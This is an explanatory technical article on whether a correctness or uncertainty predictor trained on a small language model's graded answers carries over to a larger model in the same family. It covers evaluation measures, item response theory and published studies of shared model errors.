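# Transferring an uncertainty predictor from a small language model to a larger one

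## What is an uncertainty predictor, and what does it mean to transfer one to a larger model?

A large language model, a neural network that generates text, writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. An uncertainty predictor is a trained function that outputs the probability that a given answer is correct. Developers fit it to answers already marked right or wrong, then run it on unmarked answers to decide which to trust and which to check. Transferring a predictor means using it on answers from a different model than the one that wrote the marked answers. The case of most practical interest is transfer to a larger model in the same family, which has the same developer and a similar design but more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

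Suppose an operator runs a question-answering service on a model with 8 billion parameters. Reviewers have graded several thousand of its answers, and a predictor trained on those grades sends doubtful answers to a person. The operator now wants to switch to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The old grades apply only to the small model's answers, and the larger model may correctly answer questions the small one got wrong. Grading several thousand new answers would cost money and take weeks, so the operator would like to keep the old predictor, at least at first. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes the same problem for monitoring tools when a model is upgraded, and adds cases where the old training data no longer exist, cannot cross a privacy boundary or belong to an outside vendor.

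Here, the source model is the 8-billion-parameter model, whose graded answers trained the predictor, and the target model is the 70-billion-parameter model, whose errors the operator wants to estimate. Much of the literature also uses "transfer" to mean applying a predictor to new questions while keeping the same model. The operator instead keeps the same questions and changes the model.

### How to build a predictor

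Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give a definition that fits nearly all the work in this area. Write x for the question, y for the model's answer and s for the score that a grader gives y by comparing it with a true answer. The predictor is a function g with

g(x, y) ≈ E[ s(y, y_true) | x, y ].

When the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expectation on the right-hand side is the probability that the answer is correct. The function g takes the question and the particular answer as inputs, but not the true answer, which is unknown when g is used.

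Building an uncertainty predictor takes four steps. First, the developer collects the source model's answers to questions that have reference answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, drew about 20,000 examples from 16 public question sets. Some of the model's answers must be wrong. If all the questions are easy, nearly every answer is labeled "right" and the predictor has little to learn from. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) starts from this problem.

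The next step is to label each answer as correct or incorrect. The simplest graders compare strings. *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) counted a trivia answer as correct if it matched an accepted answer exactly or scored at least 0.8 on word overlap. Rules like this can mark a correct paraphrase wrong, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" share almost no characters. Human reviewers or a second language model can grade the answers instead. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors on labels from a word-overlap score, a learned text-comparison score and a model judge, and the judge's labels consistently gave the best results. A predictor learns its grader's mistakes, so an operator who compares two models should grade both in the same way to avoid mistaking a difference between graders for a difference between models.

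The third step is to choose what the predictor takes as input. There are four main kinds.

- **Text.** The question and the answer as written. This is available for any model, including one that the operator can only reach through a paid interface.
- **Token probabilities.** At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (word or word-piece) in its vocabulary. If the probability spreads over many tokens, the entropy is high, which often goes with a wrong answer. Averaging the entropy over all the tokens of an answer gives a confidence score that needs no training whatsoever.
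- **Attention.** These are the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one. A common summary is the lookback ratio: the average attention on the prompt, divided by the sum of that and the average attention on the answer so far.
- **Hidden activations.** Each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the later layers compute from those lists. Many predictors use just one list, from the last layer at the last token of the answer.

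Attention and activations require access to the model's internals, which in practice means running the model oneself or having a cooperative provider.

Last, the developer fits a classifier. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. Srey and colleagues first rescale each input number by its average and spread in the training data, then compute

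P(correct) = σ(w · f + b),

where f is the list of rescaled inputs, w holds one weight per input, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to lower a loss that punishes confident mistakes hardest. They also tried small neural networks in place of the formula, and for the strong inputs (activations and attention) the gain was slight.

A probe can only use what the frozen activations already contain, whereas low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the model slightly. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the value that Kapoor and colleagues used, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They gave the adapted model the question and the proposed answer,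 followed by a prompt asking whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. A plain probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but doing well on open-ended questions required LoRA. Kapoor and colleagues found that about a thousand graded answers were enough for LoRA to do well on those questions.

### How to tell whether it works

Take ten answers from one model, with the predictor's confidence in each and the label that the grader gave it afterwards.

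| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Label | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Wrong answer 3 has two right answers above it, wrong answers 7 and 8 have five each, and wrong answer 10 has all six. That puts 18 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75.

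Calibration is a separate matter. A predictor is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |.

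With bins 0.2 wide, answers 1 to 4 fall together. Their average confidence is 0.90 and three of the four are right, a gap of 0.15. Answers 5 to 7 average 0.70 with two of three right, and answers 8 to 10 average 0.30 with one of three right, a gap of 0.033 both times. So the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.08. (Researchers normally use ten bins and hundreds or thousands of answers. Ten answers would tell them very little.)

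A predictor can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Halving every confidence in the table keeps the order the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but the ECE rises to 0.27. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 brings the ECE down to zero, because six of the ten are right, but the predictor can then no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. In real predictors, too, one measure can change much more than the other. When Kapoor and colleagues added a training term that kept the adapted model close to the original, ECE fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

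This matters because much of the evidence covers only ranking. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of the 146 that tested against correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures. A paper that claims a predictor "works" on another model may therefore not have tested whether its probabilities are accurate there.

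A model's base rate is the share of its answers that are correct on a given set of questions, 0.6 in the table. Adding more correct answers of the same kind leaves AUROC roughly unchanged but can make the predictor's probabilities inaccurate. Researchers often set the base rate by hand. Dardini and Calegari trained and tested on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, although the models' natural accuracy on one of their question sets, NQ-Open, was only 17% to 23%. The base rate is likely to rise when the operator switches to a larger model from the same family, because the larger model will usually be correct more often.

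The operator uses the scores for selective prediction, in which the system answers only when confidence passes a threshold and sends the rest to a person or another model. At a threshold of 0.7, the service in the table would release answers 1 to 6. Its coverage (the share it answers) would be 60%, and one of the six released answers would be wrong, compared with four in ten without a filter. At 0.9, it would release two answers, both right.

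Small differences in AUROC can matter a lot here. On trivia questions answered by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Dardini and Calegari's predictor had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.847 for average token entropy, which needs no labels. When they allowed a 5% error rate among released answers, they could release 18.3% of all answers using the predictor but only 6.2% using token entropy.

### Four arrangements that pass for the same thing

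The phrase "a small model predicts a large model's errors" can describe several set-ups. They differ in which model's answers someone had to grade, and in what the predictor takes as input once the large model is running.

- **The old predictor on the new model's internals.** The operator trains on the 8-billion model's activations or token probabilities, with the 8-billion model's labels, and then feeds in the 70-billion model's activations or probabilities. The inputs must have the same shape for this to be possible at all, and raw activations usually do not. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and its 32-billion sibling has 64. Dardini and Calegari got round this by averaging every answer's activations down to a block of fixed size, 12 × 32 × 128 numbers, whatever the model.
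- **The old predictor on the new model's text.** The predictor takes the question and the answer as written, so the target's internals never come into it. It may still be a probe. Srey and colleagues passed one model's claims through a second model and applied the probes they had already trained on that second model. The activations in question came from the reader and not from the writer.
- **The small model trained on the large model's labels.** The 70-billion model answers, a grader marks those answers, the small model processes each question and answer to produce activations, and a classifier learns to map the activations to the marks. Liu and colleagues set this up in general form, with a "target LLM" that answers and a "tool LLM" that supplies the inputs.
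- **Only a calibration setting.** The confidence comes from the 70-billion model's own token probabilities, and the operator carries over nothing but a correction tuned on the small model, such as a temperature (a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme). Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to choose temperatures for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a model from Meta, and found that the same temperatures also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion versions.

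Reusing the predictor on internals, reusing it on text, and carrying over a calibration setting are all transfer in the strict sense, because nobody has to grade the large model's answers first. Researchers also call this frozen transfer when the predictor gets no further training on the large model's labels. The main alternative to transfer is to train the small model on the large model's labels. This works without access to the large model's internals, but someone has to grade its answers first.

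Kapoor and colleagues conclude that one strong model can estimate the uncertainty of many others, including closed ones, provided a small labelled dataset is available or can be generated. If those labels grade the other models' answers, the operator still has to collect new grades. Results of this kind are easy to mistake for evidence about transfer, so it is worth checking whose answers the grader marked.

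### Transfer loss and transfer gain

An AUROC of 0.78 for the old predictor on the new model means little by itself. It needs two comparisons.

One is with a target-trained predictor, the same kind of predictor trained on the target model's own graded answers. The transfer loss is

transfer loss = AUROC of the target-trained predictor − AUROC of the transferred predictor.

This difference is what the operator gives up by not grading new answers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the same quantity for monitoring probes, under the name "gap". For its weakest target, Qwen2.5-3B, probes trained on other models averaged an AUROC of 0.713, which was 0.167 below that of a probe trained on Qwen2.5-3B itself.

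The other comparison is with a label-free baseline, a confidence score that needs no graded answers from any model, such as the target's own average token entropy:

transfer gain = AUROC of the transferred predictor − AUROC of the best label-free baseline on the target.

Reporting only the loss or only the gain can mislead badly. Suppose the transferred predictor scores 0.78, one trained on the target model scores 0.82, and token entropy scores 0.80. The loss is only 0.04, which sounds like a success. But the gain is −0.02, so the operator would have done better to use token entropy, which the new model produces anyway. Conversely, a large gain over a poor baseline may hide that a few days of grading would have led to a much larger one.

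Loss and gain add up to the difference in score between the target-trained predictor and the label-free baseline, which is often small. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set in Dardini and Calegari's main comparison, their trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.825 and the best label-free score was 0.741. On those figures, a predictor that lost more than about 0.08 in transfer would do worse than the label-free baseline. When they moved a predictor from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.520, while one trained on Qwen3-32B scored 0.868, a transfer loss of 0.348. The exact gain can't be calculated because their label-free comparison covers only the smaller models. But token entropy scored between 0.755 and 0.847 for Qwen3-8B on the same three question sets, so unless it does far worse on Qwen3-32B, the gain is heavily negative.

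A transferred temperature or other calibration setting has to be evaluated with ECE, by comparing it with a setting tuned on the target's labels and with no correction. AUROC is unsuitable because it measures ranking, which comes from the target model's own probabilities and hardly changes with the setting. Both AUROC differences will therefore be near zero whether the setting is good or bad.

A predictor trained on the target model is the usual upper bound for a transferred one, but its score depends on how many graded answers it was trained on. On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, Dardini and Calegari's predictor scored 0.886 with all its training data, 0.855 with a quarter and 0.815 with a tenth, which was still about 3,800 graded answers. With a tenth of the data, it did worse than token entropy, which scored 0.847 without any graded answers. Measuring transfer loss against a predictor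 trained on 38,000 labels therefore overstates what an operator who could grade only a few thousand answers would lose by transferring.

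## Why should a small model's mistakes say anything about a larger model's?

The predictor learned about errors only from the smaller model, so it can help with the larger one only if the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. They might, because some questions are harder than others for almost any model. A predictor that has learned the signs of a hard question, such as an obscure name or a long chain of steps, should then be somewhat useful whichever model is answering.

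### Shared difficulty

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind much exam scoring, puts this in a formula. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty.

The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. It rises whenever P rises, so ranking questions by logit is the same as ranking them by probability. If a large model's ability is 1.5 higher than a small model's, every question's logit is also 1.5 higher for the large model. All the probabilities are therefore higher, but the questions stay in the same order.

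Take 300 questions in three equal groups, with difficulties −2, 0 and 2. The small model has ability 0 and the large one 1.5. The formula gives these counts of right and wrong answers:

| Difficulty | Small model: right / wrong | Large model: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88 / 12 | 97 / 3 |
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 82 / 18 |
| 2 | 12 / 88 | 38 / 62 |

Suppose that a predictor has only the group to go on, so it gives all 100 questions in a group the same confidence. In the AUROC, a tied pair counts as half. For the small model:

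- right answers in the easiest group against wrong answers in the other two: 88 × (50 + 88) = 12,144
- right answers in the middle group against wrong answers in the hardest: 50 × 88 = 4,400
- ties within a group: (88 × 12 + 50 × 50 + 12 × 88) / 2 = 2,306

The total is 18,850 out of 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. For the large model, the same three lines are 97 × 80 = 7,760, 82 × 62 = 5,084, and 2,061.5 for ties. They add up to 14,905.5 out of 217 × 83 = 18,011 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83.

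The small drop from 0.84 to 0.83 is not a transfer loss. A predictor trained on the large model's own labels, with the same input, would put the three groups in the same order and would also score 0.83. (The probabilities are another matter: the old predictor would still give the middle group 50%, when the large model gets 82% of it right.)

### Errors that only one model makes

In the Rasch model, chance also affects each answer, so the two models won't necessarily make the same mistakes. If chance affects them independently given a question's difficulty, both models are right on 131 of the 300 questions, both are wrong on 64, only the small one is wrong on 86, and only the large one is wrong on 19.

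On the 64 questions that both models get wrong, the small model's labels are also correct for the large model. The 86 errors that only the small model makes lead to false alarms, because they train the predictor to give low confidence to answers that the large model gets right. The operator then reviews some answers unnecessarily. The 19 errors that only the large model makes are worse. The small model got those questions right, so training on their "right" labels raises the predictor's confidence where the large model fails. At any sensible threshold, the operator would release those wrong answers. Grading more of the small model's answers can't fix this, since it would only add more "right" labels on similar questions.

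A predictor that had learned the small model's weaknesses perfectly, including its luck, would give confidence 1 wherever that model is right and 0 wherever it is wrong. Its AUROC would be 1 on the small model but 0.69 on the large one, where it would give confidence 1 to 131 of the 217 right answers and 0 to 64 of the 83 wrong ones. The crude predictor that had only the three groups scored 0.83. Learning more about the small model can therefore make transfer worse, if what the predictor learns is peculiar to that model.

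Researchers can also test the Rasch model by dividing the number of questions that only the large model gets wrong by the number that only the small model gets wrong. This ratio should be the same at every level of difficulty. Here it is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, in all three groups. If the ratio varies widely from one type of question to another, the models don't share a single scale of difficulty.

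### How well does a single scale fit?

The overlap between two models' mistakes varies a good deal. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the right and wrong answers of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One of the tasks, Web of Lies, has 122 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. A perfect predictor of BgGPT's errors on that task would therefore have an AUROC of 0 when used to predict Hebrew-Gemma's.

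Those two models are an extreme case, since each presumably gave the same word every time, but closely related models can show milder versions of the same pattern. Two variants of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which differ in the last stage of their training, differed by 17 correct answers over the whole collection. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, one was ahead by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other by about 35 points when it was C. Some of this comes from how multiple-choice answers are scored. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same but scored the option's letter instead of its text, the patterns depended more on which option was correct. An operator whose service gives free-text answers should see less of this effect.

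One way to relax the Rasch model is to let questions differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply each separates strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter model multiplies the logit by this number:

logit P(correct) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

When questions differ in discrimination, the one that is harder for the small model can be easier for the large one. For example, one question might have a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, and another a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 0.5. The small model from the earlier example would have a 27% chance of answering the first correctly and a 38% chance on the second, while the large model would have 88% and 56%. A predictor that ranked the two questions correctly for the small model would rank them incorrectly for the large one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the one-parameter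 and two-parameter versions on 53 sets of answers, and the two-parameter version fitted better on all 53. This is weak evidence, because a version with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as the simpler one it contains.

A stronger test is to predict answers that were held out from fitting. Luo and colleagues started with a statistical model that already let each language model's strengths vary by task and by correct answer. Adding a term for how well each language model suits each question reduced the prediction error (log loss) on held-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332, with improvement in all ten repeats. So question-by-question differences between language models are real and fairly stable, though the gain is modest compared with what ability and difficulty already explain.

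### Small and large models on the same questions

*Predicting on the Edge* by Narayan, Jiang and colleagues (2022) is the most direct early study of the step from a smaller model to a larger one. They took four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, trained ten copies of each on six text datasets, and sorted the test examples by how uncertain the smallest model was.

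The larger models improved mostly on the examples where the smallest model was least certain, and did not improve at all on a large share of the rest. When Yahoo questions were sorted by topic, the models' accuracy differed only on topics where the smallest model scored below about 75%. The 3-billion-parameter model repeated errors from across the smallest model's whole range of certainty, including confident mistakes. Still, models of every size did worst, on average, where the smallest was most uncertain. Groups of examples ranked by that uncertainty kept the same order of accuracy in the larger models, though the gaps between groups shrank.

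On some datasets, the larger models did slightly worse than the smallest model on the examples it was most sure of. With Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, Narayan and colleagues got a better result by sending the 3-billion-parameter model only the 15% of examples that the smallest model was least sure of than by sending it everything, so the smallest model was more accurate on the other 85%. In any pairing with the 3-billion model, using the small model's own uncertainty to decide which examples to send improved accuracy by at most about half a percentage point over the better model in the pair. Part of this advantage also comes from selection, because the examples on which the small model is confident include some it got right by luck. A larger model can do worse on those examples without the questions being harder for it.

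They also found that retrained copies of the same small model disagreed on 0.4% of the toxicity examples in the most certain group and 21% in the least certain. Teaching a predictor to recognize an error is of little use if retraining the same network changes that error.

These were small networks trained for one task at a time. More recent work allows rough counts of all four outcomes for modern models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three of 7 to 9 billion and trained them on 15 language tasks. The small models averaged 79.2% accuracy and the large ones, trained on correct labels, 86.3%. Counting a question as correct if either model got it right would give 89.2%, so the small model was right and the large one wrong on 2.9% of the questions.

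In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave medical exam questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model scored 8.7 points higher on average. DeepSeek's two models scored nearly the same, although V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Of 2,576 questions, V4 Pro correctly answered 90 that V4 Flash got wrong. Given their total scores, V4 Flash must have correctly answered about 80 that V4 Pro got wrong.

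The last pair, from the data of Luo and colleagues, is a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has under 4 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Llama. The Phi model got 3,253 questions right and the DeepSeek model got 3,239. On 2,158 questions, exactly one of them was right. The other figures in the table below follow from these published totals. The last column gives the AUROC, on the large model, of a predictor that reproduces the small model's grades perfectly. An operator would get that score by asking the large model the same questions and using the small model's old grades as the predictions.

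| Pair | Both right | Only small wrong | Only large wrong | Both wrong | Large model's errors that the small one avoided | AUROC of the small model's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-group example | 43.6% | 28.6% | 6.4% | 21.4% | 23% | 0.69 |
| 1–3 billion and 7–9 billion (Goel and colleagues) | 76.3% | 10.0% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 21% | 0.84 |
| V4 Flash and V4 Pro (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 85.4% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 28% | 0.84 |
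| Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek 70B (Luo and colleagues) | 37.6% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 24.9% | 43% | 0.62 |

In the two middle rows, roughly a quarter of the large model's errors fall on questions that the small one got right. The Rasch example gives about the same share from chance alone, so this is not evidence against shared difficulty. The bottom row shows that two models of very different sizes can have nearly equal accuracy but quite different weaknesses. Phi-3-mini got 92% of the questions on adjective order right, against 56% for the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 22% of those on geometric shapes, where the larger model again got 56%. The larger model also did very badly on yes-or-no questions, with an estimated penalty of 2.2 on the logit scale, which is more than the difference in ability between the two models in the Rasch example. Because the models in the bottom row have different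 developers and nearly equal accuracy, they are a poor guide to an upgrade within a family.

Some of the overlap in such counts comes from the questions themselves. All twelve models in the main comparison missed 65 of the roughly 200 medical questions that both DeepSeek models missed. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for about six in ten of the questions that every model missed across their four question sets. A predictor can learn to flag such questions and will then appear to transfer well, but in use it would send correct answers for review.

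### Do models from one family share more errors?

Counts of shared errors need a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on right or wrong for at least 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The usual correction is error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same questions. It is about 0.67 for the DeepSeek pair in the table, about 0.24 for Phi-3-mini and the 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.30 for the three-group example. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to include which wrong option each model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, they found that this similarity rises with accuracy, even between models from different developers. But they compared each model with others of about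 the same accuracy, so their result doesn't cover pairs of a weak and a strong model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of pairs of models, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

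They then fitted a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while each standard deviation of difference in size subtracted 2.2. On these figures, belonging to the same family aligns two models' errors far more than an ordinary size difference separates them. Two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree about 7 points more than a pair with one above and one below. A large accuracy gap would therefore cancel about half of the family's advantage.

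Two problems weaken this evidence for transfer. Many of the models on that leaderboard are retrained versions of one base model, so "same architecture" often means the same original weights rather than a small and a large model from the same family. The measure also leaves out every question that only one model gets wrong, which is where transfer fails. Kim and colleagues also report a version that counts all questions on which at least one model errs. An average pair with different developers and architectures gave the same answer on 24% of these. Adding the coefficients for a shared developer and architecture brings that to about 39%. When the two answers match on one of these questions, both are wrong, so both models err on at least that share of the questions.

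Models from the same family don't make more similar errors on every task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters for rough estimates of quantities and measured how far off each answer was. The average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme quantities. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. The errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from one model and 0.59 when they came from different models. The difference comes from errors that one model repeats and others don't. A predictor trained on that model would learn these errors, but they would not help it predict another model's mistakes.

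Other small studies disagree in the same way. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both tended to count too few items, whereas the wrong counts of a 32-billion Qwen model were too high about as often as too low. That suggests a family trait that survives a change of size. On the other hand, *Feedback Friction* (2025) compares three Llama models on questions that they still failed after feedback. On competition mathematics, all three shared 5 of 14 failures. On graduate-level science questions they shared 7%, and on five-digit multiplication under 1%. Slips in long arithmetic may be close to random, in which case there is hardly any difficulty for a predictor to learn beyond the length of the sum. (Three-way overlap is also a stricter test than the pairwise figures above.)

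### Larger models and easy questions

Larger models fail on easy questions as well as hard ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous items from a set of simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Nearly all the leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes on nearly every benchmark, though far fewer than when scored with the original answer keys. On some benchmarks, about nine in ten apparent errors were due to faults in the benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also made mistakes on a task that is easy for a person, counting a list of 10 to 15 items.

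Such failures don't by themselves contradict the Rasch model, which requires the same questions to be hard for the small and the large model, whether or not people find them hard. If both Llama models miscount lists, a predictor trained on the smaller one can learn to give counts low confidence. The predictor has trouble when the smaller model got the easy question right, or when nothing in the question indicates what will go wrong.

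Long answers may be a growing source of errors of this second sort. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how far models from three families diverge from a stronger reference model as they write. Larger models began their answers with a knowledge gap up to 7 times smaller, but their deterioration within an answer was up to 39 times greater. The share of the divergence that a model's own token entropy does not reflect rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. These figures compare models' probabilities rather than graded answers, so they don't convert into a count of errors. If the pattern holds for graded answers, though, a predictor trained on a small model's labels would mostly learn to recognise missing knowledge, while more of the large model's errors would begin partway through an answer to a question it could have got right. The question's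 difficulty doesn't help predict those errors, so a predictor has to use the answer itself, or the activations and probabilities behind it.

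## Can a model trained to judge a small model's answers also judge a larger model's?

A predictor that takes only the text of the question and the answer can run on any model's output, so the operator could use the old predictor on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers immediately. The quality of its scores would depend on what it learned from the smaller model's answers.

Such a predictor is usually a language model with a probe or a LoRA correction added. Besides the source and the target, the setup therefore includes a reader, the model that processes the text. One model can fill two or all three of these roles.

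The correct answer to a question doesn't depend on which model answers it. A predictor that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can give "Sydney" a low confidence whichever model wrote it, so this ability transfers to a larger model without loss. When the predictor can't check an answer, it can only go by how often the small model got similar questions right. That helps with the larger model only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both. The predictor might also have learned to use a signal specific to the small model, such as an internal sign of doubt that doesn't appear in the text. In that case, it would be of little use on any other model.

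### Hard questions and wrong answers

Kapoor and colleagues ran the experiments that much of this literature starts from. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version, and trained each one on its own graded answers. They tested the predictors on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. (It was a rough grader. On five subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy was off from the human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average.)

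With LoRA, training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. LoRA also performed better than a probe on frozen activations when the question format changed. A LoRA predictor trained on multiple-choice answers did better on open-ended answers than a probe trained on open-ended answers.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much the predictors learned from the questions alone. They kept every question and the label recording whether the model had answered it correctly, but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option, so the answer no longer gave any clue to the label. A LoRA predictor trained on these examples did about as well as an ordinary probe, and much worse than a LoRA predictor trained on the real answers. So a good part of what a predictor learns is which questions the source model tends to get wrong, but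 a LoRA predictor also learns to check the answer.

They also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning) from OpenAI and from sBERT, a small open model. These classifiers did about as well as the probes trained on frozen activations from LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The embedding models didn't write the answers, so the probes can't have relied much on information found only inside the model that did.

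Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured how much each part of the input helped. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B had answered MMLU questions correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.735 from the question alone, 0.810 with the letter Llama had chosen added, and 0.857 with Llama's full response, typically a paragraph, added. About two thirds of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the question. The wording of the response added 0.047, perhaps because it contains the working and any hedging.

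### Old grades and a new model

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B itself did, and this is often cited as evidence for transfer. It isn't entirely clear whose graded answers Mistral trained on. The main text describes Mistral as "applied to" LLaMA-2, which could mean that it trained only on its own answers. But the caption to the results is about how well models "can learn to predict the correctness of a different model", which suggests that it trained on LLaMA-2's. If so, the experiment shows that a model can judge answers it didn't write, but an operator would still have to grade the new model's answers. On either interpretation, the two models are the same size and come from different developers, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from a small model to a larger one.

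Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, came much closer to the operator's problem. They had five models write long factual answers, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. The researchers trained a LoRA detector on each model, using only that model's marked text, and applied it unchanged to text from the other four. The five models included Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, so one combination tested a small model's detector on text from a much larger model in the same family.

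A detector's AUROC on other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. That loss is small compared with the gain over label-free scores. On text from Llama-3.3-70B, the best label-free score that Obeso and colleagues tried had an AUROC of 0.714, while a LoRA detector on the same model, trained on marked text from all five models, reached 0.905. A transferred detector with an AUROC 0.04 lower would still beat the label-free score by about 0.15.

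The loss from 8 to 70 billion parameters may well be larger than the typical loss, though. Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every model, and every detector did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. Transfer from small to large combines both disadvantages, because the detector is built on the smaller model and the text comes from the larger one. The labels are also imperfect, since a human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. And because the labels apply mainly to single names and dates, the detectors may miss a sentence that falsely connects two real people.

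Obeso and colleagues also trained Mistral-Small-24B on the marked text that Llama-3.1-8B had written. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of what it achieved after training on its own text. If this holds within a model family, the operator can do better than reusing the old predictor by training the new, larger model on the small model's questions, answers and grades. This requires a training run and access to the new model's weights, but no new grading.

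### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues trained a single predictor on answers from eight models: Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-8B was also the reader. Each source model contributed about 10,000 answers, which another model graded with access to the reference answers. For comparison, they trained eight separate predictors from the same reader, one on each model's answers.

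The general predictor had a higher AUROC on all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU and 0.901 against 0.869 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It also did better on Spider, where the task is to turn a question into a database query. (For Spider, they left out the models with 70 billion parameters or more.)

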